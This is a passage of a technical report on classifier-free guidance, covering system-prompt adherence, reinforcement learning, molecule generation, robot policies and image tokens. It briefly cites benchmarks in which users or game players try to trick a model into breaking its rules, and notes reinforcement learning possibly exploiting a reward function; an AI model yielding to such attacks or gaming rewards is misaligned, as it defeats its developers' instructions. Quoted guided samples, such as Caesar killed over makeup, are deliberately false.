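Weak guidance slightly improved the success rate of a single attempt, but every increase in γ reduced the number of problems that the model solved at least once. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never solved with it. Dhariwal and Nichol had measured the same loss of variety in images. This loss matters to anyone who generates many candidates and keeps the best.

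The pattern was similar when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, weak guidance raised both accuracy and the share of responses that ended in a usable answer. Strong guidance still produced usable answers, but more of them were wrong.

Since guidance nearly doubles the computation, Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice the size. They found no statistically significant difference on five of nine benchmarks. Guided models did better on two of the others, and the larger models did better on the remaining two. They conclude that guidance generally improves performance about as much as doubling the model's size, though the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

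#### The fall in entropy

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability across tokens, from zero when one token is certain to a maximum when all are equally likely. Sanchez and colleagues ran Falcon-7B on 32,902 examples and found an average entropy of 5.4 for ordinary prompted predictions and 4.7 for guided ones. If these figures use natural logarithms, guidance roughly halved the effective number of tokens the model was choosing among.

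Guidance lowers entropy, as a lower temperature does, but it also favours different tokens. Sanchez and colleagues compared the tokens that make up the top 90% of probability under each method and found that only about half were shared. They also compared guidance with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two had similar entropy but favoured largely different tokens, so guidance doesn't simply imitate a tuned model.

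In any test that samples text, guidance both favours better words and avoids unlikely ones, so a judge may prefer guided text for either reason.

### System prompts

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Sanchez and colleagues tested whether guidance makes a chatbot follow its system prompt more closely. They contrasted an edited instruction with the default one, as in the earlier example of a sad response.

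One experiment used 1,740 combinations sampled from 25 system prompts and 46 user prompts. For each combination, the chatbot GPT4All-J generated an ordinary response and a guided one, with the guidance strength γ chosen at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers compared the two without knowing which was guided, and judged which followed the system prompt better and which answered the user better.

At γ = 3, the volunteers preferred the guided response 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for answering the user, so following the system prompt more closely did not visibly worsen the answers. Answers to the user got worse from γ = 4 upward. The 71 volunteers cast 611 votes, or about 100 for each value of γ if the votes were evenly spread. The peak at exactly 3 is therefore uncertain, but 75% is well above an even split.

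Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, ran a larger test with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their baseline left out the system prompt, and a plausibility mask removed unlikely tokens. They used five sets of tests:

- The handwritten tests are 239 requests that either fit or conflict with realistic system prompts.
- The distractor tests are 504 conversations that fill the context with examples of an unrelated task.
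- S-RULES checks whether a model keeps to simple rules while a user tries to make it break them.
- TensorTrust uses attacks from a game in which players try to trick a model into granting access.
- S-IFEval puts precise requirements in the system prompt, which a program can check.

They also tested a version of the model that they had trained further on about 150,000 conversations and 30,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

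| Test | Original, γ = 1 | Original, γ = 1.5 | Further trained, γ = 1 | Further trained, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| S-RULES | 62.3 | 61.8 or 63.5 | 85.3 | 84.7 or 85.9 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| S-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

S-RULES has two guided results because Mu and colleagues also tried a baseline that removed only the rules from the system prompt.

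In the original model, the gains on the distractor tests and S-IFEval are clear, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. The S-IFEval result is particularly useful because no language model acted as judge. The changes on the other three tests are within the margin of error, and TensorTrust improved only a little more at higher γ.

After further training, guidance made almost no difference, and training alone achieved more than guidance did on every test. This supports the view that guidance above γ = 1 compensates for a condition that the model hasn't fully learned to follow. Once the model follows its system prompt reliably, guidance has less to correct, as with hard labels that a model has learned well.

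### What a missing prompt can stand for

When the baseline omits the prompt, the implicit classifier estimates whether the text followed this particular prompt. The estimate is exact only if the baseline is the average prediction over all prompts that could have come before the text so far, h. But a model with the prompt deleted predicts as if h were the beginning of a document, or whatever else such a fragment usually is in its training data.

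Suppose the prompt is "Who wrote Hamlet?" and the baseline is conditioned only on the question mark. In web text, a question mark often comes before another question or a new paragraph, so every token that looks like the start of an answer gets a high ratio, even if the answer is wrong. This matters more in free writing, where answers compete with all other continuations, than in benchmarks that compare one answer with another, where the advantage largely cancels out.

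A further problem, described in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, is that instruction-tuned models always expect a prompt, unlike image models, which saw empty prompts in training. The paper tested several substitutes for the empty prompt, and adding a request for a wrong answer to the original prompt worked best. In theory, the ratio then gives the odds that an answer is correct. However, a model asked for a wrong answer may write an obviously wrong one, which poorly represents the mistakes it makes when trying to answer correctly.

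Diffusion language models also need substitutes for the unconditional case. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) replaces the prompt with random tokens because pretraining data contains few prompt-response pairs from which to learn that case. It reports that guidance improved results on several data sets. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) describes a fully masked input as a common choice, but argues that such a fixed baseline doesn't adapt as the model becomes more certain of some words than others.

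Each baseline makes the ratio measure something different:

| Baseline | Used by | A high ratio means that the token is typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, trained on 10% of documents | Fan and colleagues | Pages with the label, compared with all pages |
| Last token of the prompt | Sanchez and colleagues | Text after this prompt, compared with text after that token anywhere |
| Default system prompt | Sanchez and colleagues | Responses to the edited instruction, compared with the default one |
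| No system prompt | Mu and colleagues | Responses that follow the instructions, compared with responses given none |
| Random tokens | *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* | Text after this prompt, compared with text after nonsense |

The prompt experiments show that the difference between two predictions contains useful information, and that amplifying this difference can make a model choose better words, even without training for the purpose. They can't show how well a model has learned a quality label, because none of these ratios measures quality. A fluent, relevant but false sentence can have a high ratio in every row of the table, including the first if the label is a topic.

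Training defines the baseline only in the experiment by Fan and colleagues (first row). This makes it more relevant to quality tokens than the studies of prompts, even though it is much smaller and its scores are noisy.

### Use in text systems in 2026

Guidance is standard in image generation, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (May 2026) states that it is "not widely adopted" for running large language models. The paper adds that models that handle both images and text usually run without guidance, because it doesn't improve them reliably. These statements are researchers' judgement of their field and aren't based on a survey of commercial products, whose sampling methods are often secret.

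One obstacle to using guidance is the extra computation and memory it requires. A guided model makes two predictions per token, and *Less is More* (2025), which studies guided reasoning, explains that it also has to store two sets of intermediate results for the text so far, called the key-value cache. This cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations even without guidance. The results of Mu and colleagues suggest another obstacle, which is that developers can train a model once to follow instructions and then run it without the extra computation and memory, leaving little for guidance to add.

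*SPREG* (2026) criticises existing methods for text because they use the same γ throughout a response, even at steps where the model needs no correction. It instead uses the entropy of the predictions to decide when to intervene. Zhou and colleagues study when guidance becomes unnecessary in masked diffusion models. In these models, it can stop once the model has settled the relevant part of the text.

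Another approach uses the implicit classifier only in training. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one reward for a whole response, shared equally by every token. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment* instead compares the model's predictions under the normal prompt and the "wrong answer" prompt at each token, and gives a larger share of the reward to tokens where the two differ most. The paper reports better results than two standard training methods on image generation and reasoning about images. For the reasoning tasks, the model generates its responses without guidance, so it needs only one prediction per token.

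## Experiments with molecules, control tasks and image tokens

A program can compute the properties of a generated molecule from its structure, and a simulator can record whether a robot reached its goal. Text quality can rarely be checked this exactly, so molecules and control tasks give cleaner evidence than text on whether guidance increases what the label measures. Images have no exact score either, but repetition, a fault of image models that generate one token at a time, is easy to count.

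These experiments also help separate two explanations of why guidance above γ = 1 can work. In the classifier explanation, the ratio of the conditional to the unconditional prediction measures how strongly a choice indicates the label, and a higher γ moves the output past the typical labelled example towards the best ones. In the bias-correction explanation, the trained model gives the label too little weight, and a higher γ corrects for this. For example, if a model's log-ratios are all half as large as they should be, guidance at γ = 2 gives exactly the correct conditional prediction, and a higher γ overshoots. If guidance only corrected biases, a model that had fully learned its labels would gain nothing from it.

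### Weighting actions by their advantage

In reinforcement learning, a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in a state s. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Q(s,a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a and then following the policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy itself would take. The difference between them is the advantage:

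A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

Frans and colleagues start from a policy π̂ and reweight its actions:

π(a|s) ∝ π̂(a|s) · f(A(s,a))

The function f must be bounded and nonnegative, and it must not decrease as the advantage grows. They prove that the new policy then earns at least as much expected reward as π̂. Suppose π̂ chooses equally often between an action with Q = 2 and one with Q = 6, so that V = 4. If f gives them weights of 1 and 3, the new policy picks the better action 75% of the time, and the average Q rises to 5.

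The proof has two steps. Within one state, Q and f both increase with the advantage, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages (Chebyshev's sum inequality). The reweighted actions therefore have an average Q of at least V, so taking one reweighted action and then returning to π̂ can't reduce the expected reward. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, extends this to a policy that takes reweighted actions at every step.

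If f meets the conditions, f^γ does too for any γ ≥ 0, so the theorem covers every guidance strength. In the example, γ = 2 gives weights of 1 and 9 and an average Q of 5.6. The theorem gives no guarantee relative to γ = 1.

Frans and colleagues label each recorded action as optimal or not, and omit the label 10% of the time so that a single network learns to predict actions both with and without it. The implicit classifier then supplies f without a separate network. The actions are continuous movements, not tokens, so the network generates each one by removing noise in 16 steps. It combines its two predictions at every step. One shared network generally worked better than a separate network for each label value, and its performance dropped less at high γ.

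### Reaching goals at three guidance strengths

Their goal-reaching experiments compare γ = 0, 1 and 3. The training data are recordings of simulated robots, without rewards. Each action is labeled with a state reached later in the same recording, as if that state had been the goal. A network trained on these labels imitates the actions that previously led to the goal. In the formula above, this imitation is ordinary conditional sampling, with f equal to the probability of reaching the goal after the action, up to a constant.

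This label is soft, because most actions only make a goal more or less likely. Guidance should therefore matter even with perfect predictions. Frans and colleagues used γ = 3 for all 24 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for five tasks and the average over all 24.

| Task | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tasks | 2.6 | 16.6 | 22.2 |
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
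| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Moving a cube, using camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Moving two cubes, using camera images | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |

Guidance at γ = 3 did better than γ = 1 in 17 tasks, equally well in 4 and worse in 3, though never by more than five points. Conditioning on the goal added about 14 points on average, compared with about 6 from the extra guidance.

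The gain was larger for two-level policies, in which one network picks an intermediate goal and another picks the actions to reach it. When Frans and colleagues guided both levels, average success on the 17 tasks they tested rose from 27.9% to 40.6%. These results fit the classifier explanation, although some networks may also have learned to rely too little on the goal.

Success generally rose with the guidance strength γ, but in some tasks it fell again once γ passed a certain value. Frans and colleagues think the policy had then moved too far from the recorded behaviour. They don't give a single value at which performance collapses. They ran all their tests in simulation.

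### A label that should make γ irrelevant

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings with rewards and can't try new actions during training. Frans and colleagues first trained a network to estimate Q and V, then labelled an action as optimal if its estimated advantage was zero or more. They compared guidance with up to four other ways to turn the same estimates into a policy, and tuned every method for each task. For guidance, they tried γ = 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3.

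Guidance had the best average result, or tied for it, in 13 of 17 tasks. It succeeded 50.0% of the time on the "square" task, compared with 15.6% for the best alternative. On a large maze it succeeded 75.0% of the time, while two other methods reached 98.3%. Results varied widely between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 43 points for guidance on that maze. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because γ = 1 was among the settings available for each task.

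Frans and colleagues remark that γ shouldn't matter in theory with a hard label like this one, yet changing it improved performance. One possible reason is that the model learned imperfectly, which would make this a case of bias correction.

Guidance may also raise the reward because of the way the sampler builds an action. A half-finished action is still noisy, so its label is uncertain even though the finished action's label isn't. Guidance can then push samples away from the other class, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' example. If the actions farthest from the bad ones also tend to be the best, this push raises the reward, even though the label doesn't distinguish good actions from excellent ones. The experiments don't show which reason matters more. The effect of distance wouldn't carry over directly to language models, because their tokens don't lie along a line with a good end and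 a bad end.

### Rewards that combine many labels

Peysakhovich and Berman extend the idea from one label to many. A chemist might want molecules that dissolve easily and pass through cell membranes, and might change how much each property matters from week to week. Reinforcement learning would need a new training run after every change. They train one model to generate molecules with stated properties, and use the reward only during sampling.

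#### From expected reward to guidance

Let y be the list of properties of a finished molecule and r(y) its reward. As before, h is the sequence so far and v a candidate next token. If the model finishes the molecule without guidance, Bayes' rule gives the expected reward after v that the report described earlier in words:

Q(v) = Σ_y r(y) · p(y|h) · [p(v|h,y) / p(v|h)]

The goal is to sample v in proportion to p(v|h) · Q(v)^γ, the same form as guidance on a single label.

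Taking logarithms leaves a logarithm of a sum. Peysakhovich and Berman replace it with a sum of logarithms, which they can compute directly from the model's log-probabilities. If r̄(y) stands for r(y) · p(y|h), rescaled to sum to 1, then Jensen's inequality gives

Σ_y r̄(y) · log [p(v|h,y) / p(v|h)] ≤ log Σ_y r̄(y) · [p(v|h,y) / p(v|h)]

The guided logit is log p(v|h) plus γ times the left side. The approximation replaces the ordinary mean of the ratios with their geometric mean, which can be much lower. For two equally weighted outcomes, a token with ratios of 1 and 1 has the same ordinary mean as a token with ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, but the second token's geometric mean is only 0.44. The method therefore undervalues a token that suits one kind of good molecule but not another.

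Two further simplifications make the method practical. The program averages over a sample of labels from real molecules, because it can't run the model for every possible y. It also standardises the rewards in that sample by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The weights then sum to zero, so the unconditional prediction cancels out, leaving a contrast between better-than-average and worse-than-average molecules, much like using the "bad" token as the baseline. But some weights are now negative, which Jensen's inequality doesn't cover, so the experiments test a looser method than the one in the derivation.

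#### The molecule experiments

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, which a language model can learn like any other text. Peysakhovich and Berman trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on about 10 billion tokens of such strings. In front of each molecule they put some or all of 25 properties, such as its weight, its number of rings and whether it contains a halogen. They computed these properties with RDKit, a chemistry program.

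The model learned these labels almost completely. More than 99% of its strings described valid molecules, and on average a molecule had over 95% of the requested properties.

The 24 reward functions depend on one to four properties each. Peysakhovich and Berman had another language model propose 50 and kept those that looked reasonable. A simple one rewards resemblance to known drugs, as measured by a standard score. A more complex one rewards a particular weight and polar surface area with as few hydrogen-bond donors as possible.

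They scaled every reward so that 0 is the average for unguided molecules and 1 is the reward of the best label, the combination of properties that scores highest. They found that label by inspecting the function, without knowing whether any real molecule has all of those properties. The table gives the mean and median over the 24 functions.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with 2 sampled labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |
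| Guidance with 8 sampled labels | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 sampled labels | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Conditioning on the best label | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Guidance with 64 labels came close to 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the median score but not on the mean. Two reward functions account for much of the gap in the means. Reinforcement learning scored 2.84 and 2.10 on them by generating valid molecules very unlike the training data, and Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether that counts as success or as exploiting the reward function. Without those two functions, the means are 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.53 for guidance. Guidance also kept the molecules diverse, and it had less tuning than reinforcement learning,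 which was tuned separately for each function.

With 64 labels, this kind of guidance needs 64 conditional predictions and one unconditional prediction for every token. Conditioning on the best label needs only one prediction and usually scored higher, so the guidance is mainly useful when the best label is unknown. With a single quality token, the best label is known, because the user wants "good". The paper doesn't report an experiment with guidance above γ = 1 on the best label itself, which would be the most directly relevant test for such a token.

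On four of the reward functions, conditioning on the best label did worse than both guidance and reinforcement learning. In the most extreme case, the reward function favoured resemblance to known drugs and penalised solubility in fat. Conditioning scored −0.14, worse than unguided sampling, while guidance scored 0.59. Peysakhovich and Berman explain that the best label in these cases asked for a high value of one property and a low value of another, although the two usually rise together. Few training molecules had that combination, so the model had little to learn from. Guidance did better because it combines labels that real molecules have. A text model with several control tokens could fail in the same way if a user asked for a combination that rarely occurs in its training data.

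Raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the reward somewhat, and raising it to 4 or 8 made no further difference. The program also excluded unlikely tokens, so this result doesn't show that strong guidance is harmless in general.

These results are the strongest support for the classifier explanation. The model had never seen the reward functions, so it can't have learned to respond to them too weakly. It also already followed the property labels closely. The contrast between predictions worked because it contained information about how the molecule would turn out.

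Peysakhovich and Berman also trained the unguided model for 50 steps to imitate its guided predictions, which made later reinforcement learning much faster. Imitating for longer helped little more and eventually made training diverge. Repeating the imitation during reinforcement learning was also unstable, probably because the conditional predictions no longer matched the molecules the changed model produced.

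The experiment used molecules instead of text because qualities rarely conflict in the usual data sets of rated responses. Helpfulness and humour, for example, are mostly independent there, and harmful responses are rare, so a model can improve one quality without giving up another. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would balance competing qualities in text.

### Robot policies

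#### Guidance on instructions

The robot agents of Żołna and colleagues choose each movement as discrete tokens, which makes them closer to language models than the agents of Frans and colleagues. In one simulated environment, a robot arm pushes blocks around a tabletop to follow a written instruction. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for three agents with different vision models.

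| Vision model | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | 83.2 | 89.0 |
| Video model | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| Video model with further training on the task | 75.0 | 75.6 |

Żołna and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but with 500 episodes per result, only the 5.8-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. A completed movement usually makes it clear which instruction was given, so the label is nearly hard. The gain probably came from making the agent follow the instruction more reliably, which is a form of bias correction.

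Guidance doesn't always help. In *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025), the policy is conditioned on a prediction of what the robot will observe next. When the task was to pick up a cube, the policy had its highest success rate, 96%, at γ = 1.

The clearest robot evidence for bias correction comes from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), which studies policies that act on what the camera shows and neglect the instruction. Its method contrasts the normal prediction with one based on vision alone. More guidance steadily reduced these vision shortcuts, but too much made the movements less accurate. The policy that relied most on vision, OpenVLA-OFT, worked best at a guidance scale of 3.0, while two others worked best at 1.5, as expected if guidance corrects bias and a stronger bias needs a larger correction.

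The same paper found that label dropout, or randomly omitting instructions during training, made the policies follow instructions less and rely even more on vision. Removing the instruction only at sampling time, with no special training, worked better, and a separate vision-only model gave the best baseline. Żołna and colleagues did not have this problem, but they hid the instruction only 2% of the time. A model may likewise follow a quality token less if developers drop it often during training, because it can predict most tokens well without it.

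#### An advantage label on physical robots

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used a label very similar to that of Frans and colleagues on physical robots. Their model turns camera images and a written command into movements. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They use those estimates to calculate the advantage of each recorded action, then compare it with a threshold for the task. They put the text "Advantage: positive" before actions above the threshold and "Advantage: negative" before the rest, except that corrections by human operators always count as positive.

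The full method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Amin and colleagues trained with label dropout so that they could use guidance, but by default they ran the robots at γ = 1. These gains therefore reflect conditional training, new practice data and human corrections, and aren't a test of guidance.

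Amin and colleagues say they avoided relying on a higher γ because strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of what the policy can do, which makes the robot move aggressively. *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes another robot policy, also reports overly aggressive motion under strong guidance. The policy keeps the direction of the guided output but rescales it to the size of the conditional output.

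Amin and colleagues adjusted the threshold instead of raising γ. With a stricter threshold, only better actions get the positive label, and ordinary conditional sampling imitates only those. A developer could do the same with text by giving the "good" token to the best tenth of passages instead of the better half. Unlike γ, the threshold can't be changed after training, and a stricter one leaves fewer positive examples to learn from. But this method needs only one prediction per token, and its target is a set of texts that exist in the data.

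### Repetition in image tokens

Some image models generate pictures the way language models generate text, by predicting one token at a time. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and represents one patch in a grid. Zhou and colleagues, in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, asked why these models depend on guidance when language models generate text well without it. They tested three models with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters.

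They first generated pictures by always taking the most likely token. The conditional prediction alone produced a nearly uniform area of colour, whatever the prompt. Using only the difference between the conditional and unconditional logits produced pictures full of detail, often too much. Ordinary guidance produced results in between. Three measures of texture, averaged over 500 pictures, showed the same pattern for most of the models.

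To find out where the uniform colour came from, Zhou and colleagues filled the first 20% of a picture with copies of one randomly chosen token and let the model continue. The table shows how much of the rest was the same token.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 52% | 55% |
| LlamaGen | 75% | 75% |
| Lumina-mGPT | 68% | 73% |

Both predictions strongly favour repeating earlier tokens. A general preference for a few particular colours can't explain these figures, because the starting token was chosen at random. The prompt didn't make repetition any less common here, so the table doesn't show that the difference between the two predictions discourages repetition. The evidence for that is the detail in the pictures made from the difference alone.

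#### How guidance outweighs a shared preference

Guidance preserves a preference that both predictions share, but it can amplify the prompt's effect enough to outweigh that preference. Suppose a picture should show an orange on a blue background, and the unconditional logit of the blue token is 2 higher than that of the orange one. The prompt raises the orange token's logit by 1.5, so blue still leads by 0.5 at γ = 1. At γ = 1.5 the prompt contributes 2.25, and orange leads by 0.25.

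The method of choosing tokens also matters. In this example, at γ = 1, always taking the most likely token never produces orange, while ordinary sampling picks it 38% of the time. Part of the repetition that Zhou and colleagues observed therefore comes from always taking the most likely token. They also tested ordinary sampling on a benchmark of detailed prompts, but every model in that comparison used guidance, so it doesn't show how well the models would have done without it.

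#### Errors at rare positions

Zhou and colleagues attribute the repetition to most of a typical picture having little texture, so the next patch usually resembles the last one. They prove a version of this for a single-layer transformer and very simple pictures. Each picture repeats one background token except for a short block of another token that represents an object. The text label determines which object appears, and each object's block starts at a fixed position.

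As the pictures get longer, this model's average training loss approaches zero, but both predictions still favour the background where the object should begin. Without guidance, the model fills the entire picture with background. Guidance with γ between 1 and 2 changes the choice at that one position. After the first object token, the model completes the block because it favours repetition, and then returns to the background.

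Zhou and colleagues conclude from the small loss that the repetition doesn't come from failed pretraining, but this is open to objection. In these simple pictures, the text and the position together determine the next token completely, so a fully correct conditional prediction would choose the object without guidance. The model gets the most important position wrong, and such positions are so rare that the error hardly affects the average loss. The theorem is therefore a clear case of bias correction, in which guidance makes the output match the training data instead of moving it beyond them.

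Since the two predictions have much in common, Zhou and colleagues also reuse part of the conditional computation for the unconditional prediction. This saves about 25% of the computation in attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. With ordinary sampling, the benchmark score fell from 80.6 to 80.4 for Emu3 and from 84.1 to 82.0 for another model, Janus-Pro.

### Consequences for quality tokens in text

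Language models also tend to repeat themselves when a program always takes the most likely token, and a "good" token is unlikely to stop the repetition entirely. But repetition is usually right in a picture and wrong in text, so it is a weaker reason to guide a language model than an image model. Zhou and colleagues didn't run experiments on text.

Their point about rare positions applies better to quality tokens. In most of a passage, the next word depends on grammar and subject and hardly at all on quality, so a quality token barely affects the training loss. A model could therefore have a very low loss and still respond too weakly to the token at the few words where a good passage differs from a poor one. In that case, guidance would bring the output closer to the good text in the training data.

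The same mechanism might help explain why Fan and colleagues' labels had little effect at γ = 1 but much more at γ = 1.5. A small increase in γ can change the most likely word at positions where the label has almost outweighed the ordinary choice. This is a guess, since nobody has checked those models position by position.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If guidance mainly corrects a bias, the best γ should move towards 1 as the model learns its label better, and developers could get the same benefit from more training or clearer labels. Mu and colleagues saw this with system prompts, where further training removed nearly all of the gain from guidance. If the gain comes from the implicit classifier, a well-trained model should still improve with γ above 1, provided the label is soft, as in the goal-reaching tasks. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training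 the same text model for different lengths of time on votes from individual raters and finding the best γ for each version.

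## When guidance distorts text, and what limits the damage

Guidance magnifies everything in the ratio between its two predictions, including errors and correct but unhelpful associations with the label, such as fashion blogs mentioning makeup.

### Errors in unlikely tokens

Suppose a nonsensical next token has an unconditional probability of 0.00001. The label doesn't affect how likely the token is, so the ratio of its conditional to unconditional probability should be 1, but the model's ratio is 4. Guidance raises that 4 to the power γ. The table shows the result and the chance that a 500-token text contains at least one such token if one is available at every step.

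| γ | Increase in weight | Probability per step | Chance of at least one in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.004% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.008% | 4% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.016% | 8% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.064% | 27% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.0% | 99% |

At γ = 5 the text contains about five of these tokens on average, and the model has to continue from each one.

A fourfold error of this kind is easy to make because training hardly penalises it. Giving the token a probability of 0.00004 instead of 0.00001 raises the average loss at that position by about 0.000016 nats. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unlikely at any given position, so some will have ratios that are far too high, and a large γ strongly boosts those tokens.

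The program has to exclude the token before applying guidance. At γ = 7, guidance raises the token's probability to 14%, and ordinary truncation afterward, such as nucleus sampling, would usually keep it.

#### Plausibility masks and nucleus limits

Mu and colleagues took their plausibility mask from contrastive decoding, a method that Li, Holtzman and colleagues published in 2022. In its original form, the rule keeps a token only if its probability is at least α times that of the most likely token, so it is stricter when one word clearly fits than when many would do. With α = 0.1, the value Mu and colleagues used, the minimum is 4% when the most likely token has a probability of 40%, and 0.5% when it has 5%.

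For molecules, Peysakhovich and Berman kept only the smallest set of tokens holding 95% of the unconditional probability. They did this because ratios with small denominators are unstable and because, in their method, weighting outcomes by their overall frequency gives rare tokens too much influence.

With a control token, it matters which prediction is used to exclude unlikely words. If the "good" token raises a word's probability from an unconditional 0.5% to 10%, the unconditional nucleus may exclude the word even though the label is supposed to promote it. A mask on the conditional prediction with α = 0.1 always keeps the word, because the cutoff is a tenth of the highest token probability and so can't exceed 10%. Peysakhovich and Berman had up to 64 conditional predictions per step and therefore no single one to use, but a model with one quality token has only one.

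So far, the mask has given only "modest gains" in tests by Mu and colleagues, who tried several thresholds. This fits the table, since their main results used γ = 1.5, which increases a fourfold error only to eightfold.

Masks also have a theoretical drawback. At γ = 1, masked guidance no longer gives the ordinary conditional distribution, and the model cannot produce any text with even one excluded token, however good the text is. If the excluded tokens hold 2% of the unconditional probability at each step, only about one in 24,000 unguided texts of 500 tokens avoids them all. The implicit classifier still predicts quality as if the model could write the excluded tokens later. Few users will miss those texts, but correcting guided sampling with weights can then reach only a restricted version of the sequence-level sharpened distribution.

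A mask doesn't correct errors among plausible tokens. If the model overstates the ratio of a reasonable but wrong word by 30%, that word's weight is 3.7 times too large at γ = 5. Only better predictions or a lower γ reduce this error.

### When the label outweighs the facts

Guidance can produce some of its worst text even when the implicit classifier makes no error. Fan and colleagues gave their model the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. A negative γ steers the text away from the label.

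| γ | Reason for the assassination | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | He had killed too many people and become too dangerous | Senators and officials plot against him |
| 0 | He was trying to become king | He flees to Greece to escape the Roman legions |
| 1 | His assassins feared for their power | Men's tunics, and a stricter dress code after his death |
| 2 | His taste in makeup | Makeup as medicine and protection from the sun |
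| 4 | He wore too much jewellery | Napoleon, Alexander the Great and royal earrings |

The text at γ = 0 is already unreliable, since Caesar did not flee from the legions to Greece. But the reasons given at γ = 0 and γ = 1 are both sensible, and at γ = 1 the text turns to fashion only in the sentence after the reason. From γ = 2, the label determines the reason itself.

Made-up numbers show how abruptly this can happen. Suppose that without the label, the model gives a political reason 99.9% of the time and a fashion reason 0.1% of the time. With the label, the fashion reason rises to 5%, a 50-fold increase. At γ = 2 its probability is 73%, and at γ = 4 it is practically certain. The classifier's output is correct, since a text blaming makeup probably does come from a fashion blog. But historical accuracy enters the formula only through p(v|h), whose exponent stays at 1 while the exponent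 on the label grows.

A plausibility mask would probably not have prevented this, because it filters one token at a time and each word in "of his taste in makeup" is a reasonable continuation of the words before it.

Fan and colleagues present the samples as evidence of both hallucination and how strongly the labels steer. They say such absurdities occur "sometimes" but don't report how often. A label that suits the prompt or a lower γ reduces the conflict. A quality label should conflict with the facts less than a fashion label, but it protects accuracy only as far as the labelling process rewarded it. If raters preferred confident explanations, guidance would favour a confident explanation even when the correct answer is that nobody knows.

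### Exaggerated surface features

When labels correlate with length, formality or stock phrases, a correct implicit classifier also learns these features, and guidance then amplifies them beyond their level in the labelled text.

Guidance can nearly eliminate short answers, even when almost one good text in five is short. In the earlier example, good texts average 1,000 tokens and bad ones 200. If half of all texts are good, 41% of unguided texts end within 200 tokens. Adding the "good" token lowers this to 18%, the correct share for good texts. Guidance at γ = 3 lowers it to 3% and raises the average length from 1,000 tokens to about 1,500.

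The effect weakens as the text grows, which limits its size. After 1,000 tokens, the length alone makes it about 98% certain that the text is good, so stopping is hardly evidence against that, and the ratio for the end-of-text token is close to 1. This kind of exaggeration therefore happens mostly early in a text, as long as the model's two predictions are consistent with each other.

Evidence from real text consists mostly of examples. Fan and colleagues guided completions of "Paris is known for" with different web addresses. The address of the *New York Times* produced a numbered list of four one-word descriptions ("Big", "Beautiful", "Rich", "Old"), each followed by a sentence repeating the word. The address of Reddit produced chatty text about a community of actors, which ended by announcing that the community was called "REDdit". Both samples have a recognisable format or tone but very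 little information. They don't show how much guidance contributed, because the paper doesn't print completions for the same prompts at γ = 1.

Besides improving the labels, a developer can give each training text a separate length token and keep that token in both predictions. By Bayes' rule, the ratio then becomes p(c|length,h,v) / p(c|length,h). This measures quality among texts of the same length, so guidance does not push the answer to be longer. The same approach would work for formality or subject if the training data contain enough good and bad examples of each kind.

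### Loss of variety

A high enough γ concentrates probability on the texts that the implicit classifier scores highest, but variety doesn't have to fall as soon as γ starts to rise. The table uses the earlier example of three endings, whose chances of being good are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The last column converts the entropy into an effective number of endings, which is 3 when all are equally likely and 1 when only one remains.

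| γ | Ending A | Ending B | Ending C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 2.45 |
| 1 | 42.9% | 35.7% | 21.4% | 2.89 |
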